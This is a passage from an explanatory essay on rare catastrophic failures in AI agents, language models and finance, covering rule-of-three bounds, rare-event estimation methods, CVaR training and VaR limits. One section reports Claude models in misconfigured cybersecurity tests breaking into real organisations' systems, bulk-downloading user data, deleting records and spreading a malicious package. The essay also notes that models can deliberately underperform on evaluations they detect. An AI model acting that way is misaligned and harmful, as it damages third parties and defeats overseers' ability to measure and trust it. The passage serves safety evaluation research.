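*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) shows that which agents look safest can depend on how disaster is defined. The paper describes agents trained to defend a computer network and counts an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded a threshold. Too few varied episodes were available for training on the worst cases. Among three versions without a safety constraint, the one with the best average in its worst tenth of episodes also had the most catastrophic episodes, at 3.5% compared with 1.0%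 and 1.5% for the other two. A version that had to keep its operating costs within a limit had no catastrophic episodes in testing, but its average return was lower and its worst tenth of episodes was considerably worse.

Other researchers want to make failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a language model so that its performance on a few tasks accurately predicts its worst performance on many. A developer could use this forecast to learn that the model is dangerous, though the fine-tuning does not necessarily make the model safer.

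Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that two policies with the same average reward can differ greatly in their chances of an exceptionally good result. Their method gives extra weight to rare high rewards, which makes sense for tasks such as speeding up a program, where a developer can try many solutions and keep the best. Rare low rewards matter more for an agent whose mistakes are irreversible, and the method is not designed to find them.

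### Claude models in misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

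In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed an attack. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

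Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The models ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's released products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The first three incidents came from a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one incident in every 47,000 runs. They were rare because the situation that provoked them was rare. When Anthropic recreated parts of that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. In every case the newer models first stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so these rates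 may not carry over to the real world. Repeating the original tests would still have done little to reveal the problem. Anthropic did not detect misalignment this severe in its audits before release, and it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points, the model continued attacking in most cases.

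A missing training signal could encourage a shortcut that usually completes the task but occasionally does serious harm. Anthropic's evidence does not show that this happened. The company found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning. That finding does not cover recklessness, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Showing that training was responsible would require comparing versions of a model trained with and without the shortcut's harmful consequences.

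### Language models trading options

Options trading seems a natural place to look for the drift, since an agent can choose to sell insurance. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 2025 market data. In one task, the models traded around the time of 95 company earnings announcements. In another, they traded options on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, most of them very close to expiry, on 102 separate days.

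The results were the opposite of those from selling insurance. Every model's median return was negative in both tasks, and rare large gains made up for some of the losses. Across all the models, the researchers counted 38 exceptionally good episodes and five exceptionally bad ones. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a median loss of 3.2% a day in the second task but an average gain of 0.14%, because a few days were very profitable.

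The rules of the test partly produced this pattern. In the earnings task, the models could not sell options without holding something to limit the possible loss. Both tasks also stopped trading when losses reached a daily limit. The models did sell some options in the daily task, and those trades look more like the usual tail-risk strategy.

| Trade in the daily task | Winning trades, range across models | Models whose average loss exceeded their average gain | Combined profit |
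|---|---|---|---|
| Bought calls | 21–50% | 1 of 8 | −$21,400 |
| Bought puts | 33–43% | 0 of 8 | +$5,500 |
| Sold calls | 47–66% | 6 of 8 | −$3,900 |
| Sold puts | 54–82% | 6 of 8 | +$3,600 |

Sold options made money more often than bought ones, but their gains were usually smaller than their losses. Selling options normally works this way, so the pattern is weak evidence of the models' preferences. The table counts each contract separately, so some of the sold options may have been one half of a safer combination. The sample also lacked a severe crash. The fund never fell by more than about 3.5% between the open and the close on the sampled days, so the profit on sold puts could itself be a peso problem.

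More importantly, Luo and colleagues tested existing models without training them on trading profits, so the models had no opportunity to learn to collect premiums because it was rewarded. The results show how these models trade under these rules, but they can't show whether reinforcement learning favours hidden tail exposure.

### An experiment that would test the drift

A direct test would train copies of the same language model to trade in a simulated options market, with profit as the reward. The simulator would set prices so that selling crash insurance lost money on average but paid well in ordinary periods. One group would train on histories without crashes, a second on histories with crashes at their true frequency, and a third on histories with many more crashes, reweighted as Frank and colleagues proposed. The experimenters would record how much insurance each copy sold throughout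 training, then test every copy in the same set of crashes.

If the missing signal causes the drift, the first group should sell more and more insurance and the third should learn to avoid it. The second group's results should depend on luck, so it would need many separate training runs. Repeating the experiment with and without clipping and normalisation would show whether those adjustments make the problem worse, as they do in the 50-episode example. To test for relapse, the experimenters could train some copies on histories with crashes until they stopped selling insurance, then continue their training without crashes.

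Unlike Lipton and colleagues' agents, a language model has read about market crashes before its first trade. That knowledge might keep it cautious, or a long run of rewards might wear the caution away. To find out, the experimenters could give other copies of the model an unfamiliar game with the same payoffs but no mention of markets or insurance. If only those copies drifted toward the risky strategy, knowledge of crashes, rather than the reward, would be keeping the others cautious.

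The same design would work for coding agents. The task could include a shortcut, such as skipping a backup, that saves time on every attempt but destroys data in one in 1,000. An agent that used the shortcut 10,000 times during training would see about ten disasters, while most agents that used it 100 times would see none.

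## What a clean test record proves, and how to estimate failures it has not shown

A coding agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without destroying any data may still destroy some in deployment, but its developer can use the test results to work out how high the failure rate could be. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion of this problem to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. They were writing about medicine, where people can easily mistake a treatment that has caused no complications so far for one without risk.

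### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out every failure rate that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains, *U*, solves

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*, and *U* the 95% upper confidence bound. A system whose failure rate is above *U* would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below *U* also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

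According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%.

These tests are small compared with the use some systems get. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. The table treats each message as one trial.

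| Clean trials | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 750 |
| 2.5 billion | 3 in 2.5 billion | 3 |

### From failure rate to expected loss

Multiplying the bound by the size of the loss, *L*, bounds the expected loss at about 3L/n per trial. The policy in the opening example breaks even when *p* is 1 in 151. Ruling out a higher *p* takes a clean record of 451 periods, or more than 37 years if the periods are months. The policy's true chance of disaster is 1% per period, so it has only a 1.1% chance of a clean record that long.

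A policy that gains *g* in an ordinary period and could lose *L* in a catastrophe needs about 3(*L* + *g*)/*g* clean periods. By then it has earned roughly three times what it could lose.

The calculation also requires a value for *L*, which a clean record cannot provide. AIG could not have learned from years of steady fees how much collateral it might owe.

### Measuring a rare event

Measuring a failure rate takes much more data than putting an upper limit on it. Lo considered an event with a 5% chance of happening each year and asked how many years of data would be needed to estimate that chance with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p) divided by the number of years, so the answer is

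0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = 475 years

Fifty-nine years without the event would be enough to bound its annual probability below 5% with 95% confidence. If years are independent, an event with a 5% chance of happening each year has only about a 5% chance of not happening in that time.

Risk managers often avoid waiting for rare losses to occur by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution. They can then estimate the average and standard deviation from ordinary results and use those to calculate the probability of large losses. Lo objected that the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption, and that hedge fund returns are far from normal.

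Two older studies applied similar arithmetic to machines. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Strictly speaking, the count should start again whenever a software update changes how the cars drive.

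Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had studied a harder case in 1993, aircraft control software with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion clean hours, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They also pointed out that a clean record gives little assurance about the future. Someone who starts with no firm opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *s* clean hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 99,000 is 1%. They concluded that testing alone could not establish reliability this high.

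### Prior knowledge, dependence and changed conditions

Evaluators can draw very different conclusions from the same clean record if one knows more about the policy. Suppose a policy is either safe or has a 1% chance of disaster in each period. After 50 clean periods, an evaluator who started out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the policy is dangerous at 38%. An evaluator who has inspected the positions, and was 95% sure from them that the policy sells crash insurance, should still put it at 92%. After 300 clean periods, the first evaluator's estimate should be 5% and the second's 48%. In this example, inspecting the positions is about as informative as seeing 300 periods of results.

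*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result bounds the harm rate at about 0.57%. If an evaluator thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, a clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers the chance only to 44%, and a single harmful response would be stronger evidence than the clean result. Kaur examined eight sets of evaluations and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

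All these numbers assume independent trials. If a developer writes 1,000 test prompts from 50 templates, and the model treats all prompts from one template alike, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Independence also matters when combining safeguards. Suppose a harmful action gets through only when two safeguards both fail, and each has passed 299 tests. If their failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be below 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. *R-BED* requires evidence of independence before multiplying the bounds this way, because whatever defeats one safeguard may also defeat the other. Without that evidence, the bound stays at 1%.

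Testing separately for several kinds of failure also weakens the conclusion, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing that 5% among the checks. With ten checks, each bound then has to hold with 99.5% confidence, which raises the rule of three's bound from about 3/n to about 5.3/n, where n is the number of tests run without a failure.

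More trials cannot make up for missing conditions. If a fraction *w* of real use is of a kind that the test left out, a clean record gives no information about that fraction, and the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

w + (1 − w) × 3/n

If *w* is 1%, no number of clean trials can bring the bound below 1%. The fraction *w* may be larger than it looks if a model can tell when it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

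### Failures of a new kind

The rule of three applies to a test with no failures, but developers usually find some and fix them. The *Good–Turing estimator*, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 10,000 test sessions turn up 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 12 in 10,000.

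*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for developers who check their results during testing. A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every session, and stops once it looks low enough, has more than a 5% chance of stopping too early. The paper's bound holds at every point in the test at once, so the developer can check it as often as needed. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than Good–Turing bounds both with and without a correction for repeated checking.

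The method can also account for a known difference between test tasks and real ones, and for an automated judge that sometimes mislabels failures. But it puts an upper limit only on how often new kinds of failure will appear, not on how much harm they will do. A developer might stop testing when the chance of a new kind of failure is 0.1% per session, and that failure could be the deletion of a customer's database.

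### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used to train agents, can also measure failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. The evaluator samples from an altered system that fails often, then gives each failure less weight:

estimated failure probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here *x* is a sampled result, and *h* is 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original system produces *x* with probability *p*, and the altered one with probability *q*.

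Suppose the original system fails once in 10,000 trials and the altered one fails once in five. If every failure becomes more common by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0005. In 500 trials, the altered system fails about 100 times, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Running the original system 500 times would have only a 5% chance of producing any failures.

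Language models suit this method because a developer can calculate *p* and *q* exactly. A model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Nobody can calculate the probability of a housing crash this way, so a bank that simulates many crashes still has to assume how likely they are.

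Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much an ordinary test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, made by always picking the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request, picking each token at random according to the model's own probabilities.

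| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and the last column is very sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, the figure would be about 63% even for a model that gave no harmful answers. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, unless it made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

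To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model by *activation steering*. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it to the activity while the model was writing. Too large a multiple produces answers that the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. The results agreed with brute-force sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This reduction is far smaller than in the idealised example above, where every failure had the same weight.

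They also found that a small change in wording can matter more than any sampling error. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was about 1 in a million, but it rose to 19% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. An accurate estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when millions of people phrase the same request differently.

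### Three alternatives to steering

Steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to get if the failure is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often. The training uses a substitute score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, and it penalizes moving too far from the original model. If the failure is an agent deleting data, the score might be the probability that the agent issues any delete command.

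They tested the method on events whose true probabilities they could calculate, such as whether a certain token appears in a passage of 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples put the estimate within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million samples and, even counting the method's retraining, over 800 times as much computation. For an event that happened once in 390 passages, the method used about 59 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because retraining took far more computation than the method saved on samples.

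Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and choose which unfinished responses to continue. Suppose there are 1,000 half-written responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten seem likely to become harmful. The algorithm can replace those ten with 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keep 500 of the others, each with a weight of 0.00198. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average however poorly the algorithm predicts which responses will be harmful. It groups the responses using the model's internal activity early on and the judge's score later.

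This *weighted ensemble* method had errors of 14% to 26% on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But the harmful answers in this test were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. By the standard formula, ordinary sampling with the same budget would typically have had errors of about 7% to 28%, so the comparison does not show that either method was worth using there. On a tiny story-writing model, where the event had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

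The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the old samples. The weighted ensemble's estimates were mostly within a few per cent of the reference value, while those from steering were up to 58% off. The steered model had concentrated on the original kind of failure and produced too few examples of the new ones.

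*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a technique called *splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of likelier steps. A one-in-a-million event might take six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened. The algorithm starts with many samples of a model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing a chosen token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Parulekar and Liu compared the results with true frequencies from more than 4 billion random inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting usually avoided this, but it relied on an assumed distribution of internal activity, and some estimates were far too low where that assumption was wrong. A cruder method tended to overestimate, and it scored better whenever the scoring penalised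 underestimates heavily.

| Method | Rarest probability checked | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | About 1 in 10,000, on models including Llama-3.1-8B | Examples of the failure |
| Iterative unalignment | About 1 in a billion, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters | A score that rises as failure becomes likelier |
| Weighted ensemble | About 1 in 400 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 1 in 80,000 on a tiny model | A useful way to group unfinished responses |
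| Activation-space splitting | About 1 in a billion, on models of up to four layers | A realistic distribution of internal activity |

All four methods need access to a model's internals, so an outside evaluator who can only send it prompts can't use them. Methods that alter the model have another weakness. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of failure, the sample may contain no examples of it, as in a peso problem, and the estimate will probably be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in the sample can look steady even when this happens.

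### Extrapolating from the riskiest test inputs

Evaluators can also estimate the worst failures without producing any, if they can measure how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this as the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer will usually pass a single test, but it is more worrying than a query with a one-in-a-billion chance.

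They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory suggests that on this scale the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = as + b

The forecaster fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Setting the share to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a as the score that one query in *n* should exceed. In the invented example below, the evaluator has tested 1,000 queries, and the highest expected score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

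| Number of queries | Highest expected score | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models, using automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. To keep the experiment manageable, they mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence instead of judging full answers. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

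The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

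In these experiments the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, or when attackers adapt to the model.

### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum examined those conditions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The forecast works if the highest scores stay close to a straight line up to the size of the deployment, and if the test includes the kinds of input that will be most dangerous. They imagine a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, and that appears once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. If results on ordinary prompts don't indicate how the model handles that one, no method of extending the line can predict the failure.

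They found the same problem with prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled toxic in the data set. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, then forecast the highest such probability in a larger set of prompts. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

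Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. But a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without protection against this, the error fell while the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The standard version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

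One experiment used a game in which the model must not reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to keep the password secret cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a maze game with rare layouts full of traps, fine-tuning cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to play better did just as well. On the toxic prompts, the factor was 3.2. Because these are squared errors, the typical error in the three tests shrank by factors of roughly eight, four and two.

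A model might lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, in a part the score does not cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies in a harder version of the game. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the fine-tuned model in none. The method still needs a large set of scored inputs for training, and they tested it only on new examples of the kinds used in training. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts also left the model unable to answer normally, which they fixed by changing how the training restrained it.

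## Scoring the tail or the plan instead of the result

An estimate of a rare failure is useful only if the evaluator uses it when choosing between policies. One way is to score policies by their worst outcomes instead of their average. Another is to judge a trader's positions or an AI system's plan before the results come in.

### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. A bank with a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on one day in 20. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a specified fraction of the worst cases, here the worst 5%. Bank regulators call it expected shortfall.

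For the policy in the opening example, the worst 5% of single periods consists of the 1% in which it loses 150 and another 4% in which it gains 1. VaR shows no loss at all, because the policy still makes money at the cut-off. CVaR shows an average loss of

(0.01 × 150 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 29.2

VaR also changes abruptly with the number of periods it covers. Over five periods the chance of a disaster is 4.9%, so the 95% VaR still shows no loss. Over six periods the chance is 5.9%, and VaR jumps to 145.

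A trader with a VaR limit can exploit the cut-off. Suppose the limit is 10 per period.

| Policy | Average result | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% chance of losing 25, otherwise +1 | −0.56 | 25 | 25 |
| 1% chance of losing 150, otherwise +1 | −0.51 | No loss | 29.2 |
| 1% chance of losing 1,500, otherwise +10 | −5.1 | No loss | 292 |

The policy in the top row breaks the limit, so the trader switches to a loss that is larger and less likely. The trader can then take ten times the position without using any of the limit. CVaR rises with the position, and it still includes the loss when the loss is made rarer and larger. A 0.1% chance of losing 1,500 gives a CVaR of 29.0, almost the same as for a 1% chance of losing 150.

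Splitting a position can also hide its risk from VaR. A trading desk with a 4% chance of losing 100 has a 95% VaR of zero. If a bank has two such desks and their losses are independent, the chance that at least one loses is 7.8%, so the bank's VaR is 100. CVaR is 80 for each desk and 103 for the two together, so neither desk looks safe.

Before the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, based its requirements for trading portfolios on 99% VaR. The Financial Stability Institute's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) says that significant weaknesses in the rules left banks with far too little capital behind their trading. In 2016 the committee published new standards that replaced VaR with expected shortfall to ensure "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'", as quoted in *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. The current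 rules, which the Bank for International Settlements publishes as *Internal models approach*, base expected shortfall on the worst 2.5% of cases. Banks must calculate it daily for the whole bank and for each desk that uses its own model.

If returns follow a normal distribution, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases is almost equal to 99% VaR, so replacing VaR with that average makes little difference to an ordinary portfolio. But for a seller of disaster insurance, a policy with a 0.9% chance of losing 150 shows no loss under 99% VaR and a loss of 53.4 under the average.

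These figures all depend on the evaluator knowing the odds. An evaluator with only a record of 100 periods would average the five worst results in that record.

| Disasters in 100 periods | Chance | CVaR calculated from the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | Gain of 1 |
| One | 37.0% | Loss of 29.2 |
| Two | 18.5% | Loss of 59.4 |
| Three or more | 7.9% | Loss of at least 89.6 |

When the record contains no catastrophe, the exposed policy has a better tail score than a safe policy that earns 0.5 every period, because even the exposed policy's worst recorded results are gains of 1.

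### Training agents on their worst episodes

In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) showed how to train an agent to improve its CVaR. Earlier methods suited investors, whose choices usually don't affect market prices. The calculation is harder for an agent because its choices change what happens to it. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and keeps only the worst fraction, such as the bottom 10%. It then makes the actions in each of those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the episode's reward fell below the best reward among those kept.

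In the batch of 50 episodes from the section on AI training, the agent tries the exposed policy and the safe policy 25 times each. If one exposed episode ends in disaster, its reward is 150.5 below the cut-off, and CVaR training strongly discourages the exposed policy. If there is no disaster, the five worst episodes all come from the safe policy and earn exactly 0.5, so CVaR training changes nothing. That is better than ordinary training, which would favour the exposed policy. But if the safe policy's rewards varied slightly, CVaR training would also discourage the safe policy after a batch without a disaster, because the safe episodes would still be the worst.

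Tamar and colleagues warned that the estimates become erratic when the fraction is small, because the algorithm learns from so few episodes. They recommended importance sampling, which improved their results.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found that discarding the good episodes can stop an agent from learning at all. In one test, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target in a maze and loses a point for each step, up to 32. A short path passes a spot where a guard is on duty in 20% of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. The short path scores higher on average, but a longer path scores higher in the worst 5% of cases.

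At some stages of standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes. None of those episodes was among the worst 20 of the 400 in its batch, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, the worst 20 had reached neither the guard nor the target and all had the same score, −32, so the algorithm had nothing to correct. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

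Their solution starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, while a sampler uses importance sampling to make dangerous conditions more common. Agents trained with both methods learned the long path, but agents trained with the gradual narrowing alone learned the short one.

In a driving test, the agent followed a car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The new method reduced the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%, while standard CVaR training did worse on that measure than training on the average reward. The sampler can find the most dangerous conditions, but only among those the developer lets it vary. If the simulator had no hard braking, the agent would not learn to leave room for it.

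Newer methods try to use the episodes that standard CVaR training discards. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but treats any reward above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 0.5 in the 50-episode example, the exposed and safe policies score the same in a batch without a disaster, and any disaster counts fully against the exposed policy. Clipping large losses, as described earlier, instead reduces how much a disaster counts.

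*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) builds on the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over every level in the tail. An algorithm can learn those VaR values from all of its episodes, and adding them to standard CVaR training substantially improved the results. Luo and Delage also note that the best policy by CVaR may depend on how much the agent has already earned. An agent might therefore change how much risk it takes partway through an episode, as fund managers do after a good or bad start to the year.

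CVaR training did poorly in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, the 2026 study of agents that defend a computer network. The CVaR-trained agent had catastrophes in 9% of its 100 episodes, compared with 1.5% of 200 episodes for a similar agent trained on ordinary rewards. The paper's explanation is that the agent had not yet seen enough varied episodes for the reweighting to help. This is plausible, since the worst tenth of 100 episodes is only ten, but the study did not test it and trained each of these two agents only once.

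All these methods change how much an algorithm learns from the disasters in its sample, but they still need a simulator or some other source to supply disasters the sample lacks.

### Inspecting and limiting positions

Assessing a fund in advance means examining what it owns and what it might owe. Foster and Young wanted funds to disclose much more of this because they found that fee contracts could not screen out hidden risk.

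According to Lo, fund managers typically regard their strategies as secrets and themselves as the best judges of risk, while institutional investors want to understand the risks and may want to restrict what a manager can do. Lo called for measures that would reveal a fund's risks without giving away its methods. For example, an investor may learn less from a single weekly value at risk (VaR) of $10 million than from two figures, a VaR of $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more and $1 million otherwise. The two figures show that the fund depends on the share market, but not which trades it has made.

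Reporting positions to a regulator helps only if someone there recognises the danger. LTCM's regulator did not, and AIG's executives overlooked the collateral terms of contracts they had approved.

The space shuttle is a more encouraging case. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and very far from the managers'. Feynman collected both figures after the Challenger accident, though, so hindsight may have influenced the engineers.

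A hard limit on positions does not require an estimate of the odds of a crash. Lo's fictional put-selling fund could have sold only 277 of its first 2,300 put contracts if a rule had barred it from insuring more than its own capital. A 20% fall in the index would then have cost the fund about 13% of its capital instead of all of it, but its premium income would have dropped from $1.06 million to about $128,000.

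Whoever sets the limit still has to decide what it should count. A limit on options would not have restricted Lo's second fund, which produced the same risk by trading shares. A limit on possible losses stops good business as well as bad. Forbidding any position that could lose 150 rules out the insurer who charges enough to cover the risk, along with the seller who charges too little.

Software can check such limits before it carries out an order, and the LiveOption researchers call for similar checks on AI traders. The network-security study tested limits of this kind by letting agents restore machines from a clean copy no more than 50 times per episode, with lower limits on firewall changes and on restoring machines that showed no sign of attack. Training penalised agents for taking these actions, and a check before each action blocked it if the agent had reached the relevant limit.

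| Agent | Average reward | Restorations per episode | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without limits | −3,979 | 355 | 3.5% |
| Trained with limits | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0 of 600 |
| Takes no action | −6,792 | 0 | 0 of 140 |

The limits removed the catastrophic episodes, but doing nothing also removed them and earned a slightly better average reward. The constrained agent may have avoided catastrophes mainly by doing less.

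The same study also trained a network on past episodes to predict whether an action would lead the agents to exceed a budget within the next 100 steps. If the predicted risk of too many restorations was above 5%, the software chose a different action. This reduced the share of episodes with too many restorations from 13.8% to 5%, although the firewall budget was still exceeded in 31% of episodes. The training episodes included many such overruns, and a developer would not have comparable data for a disaster that has never happened.

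### Rewarding a plan that an overseer expects to work

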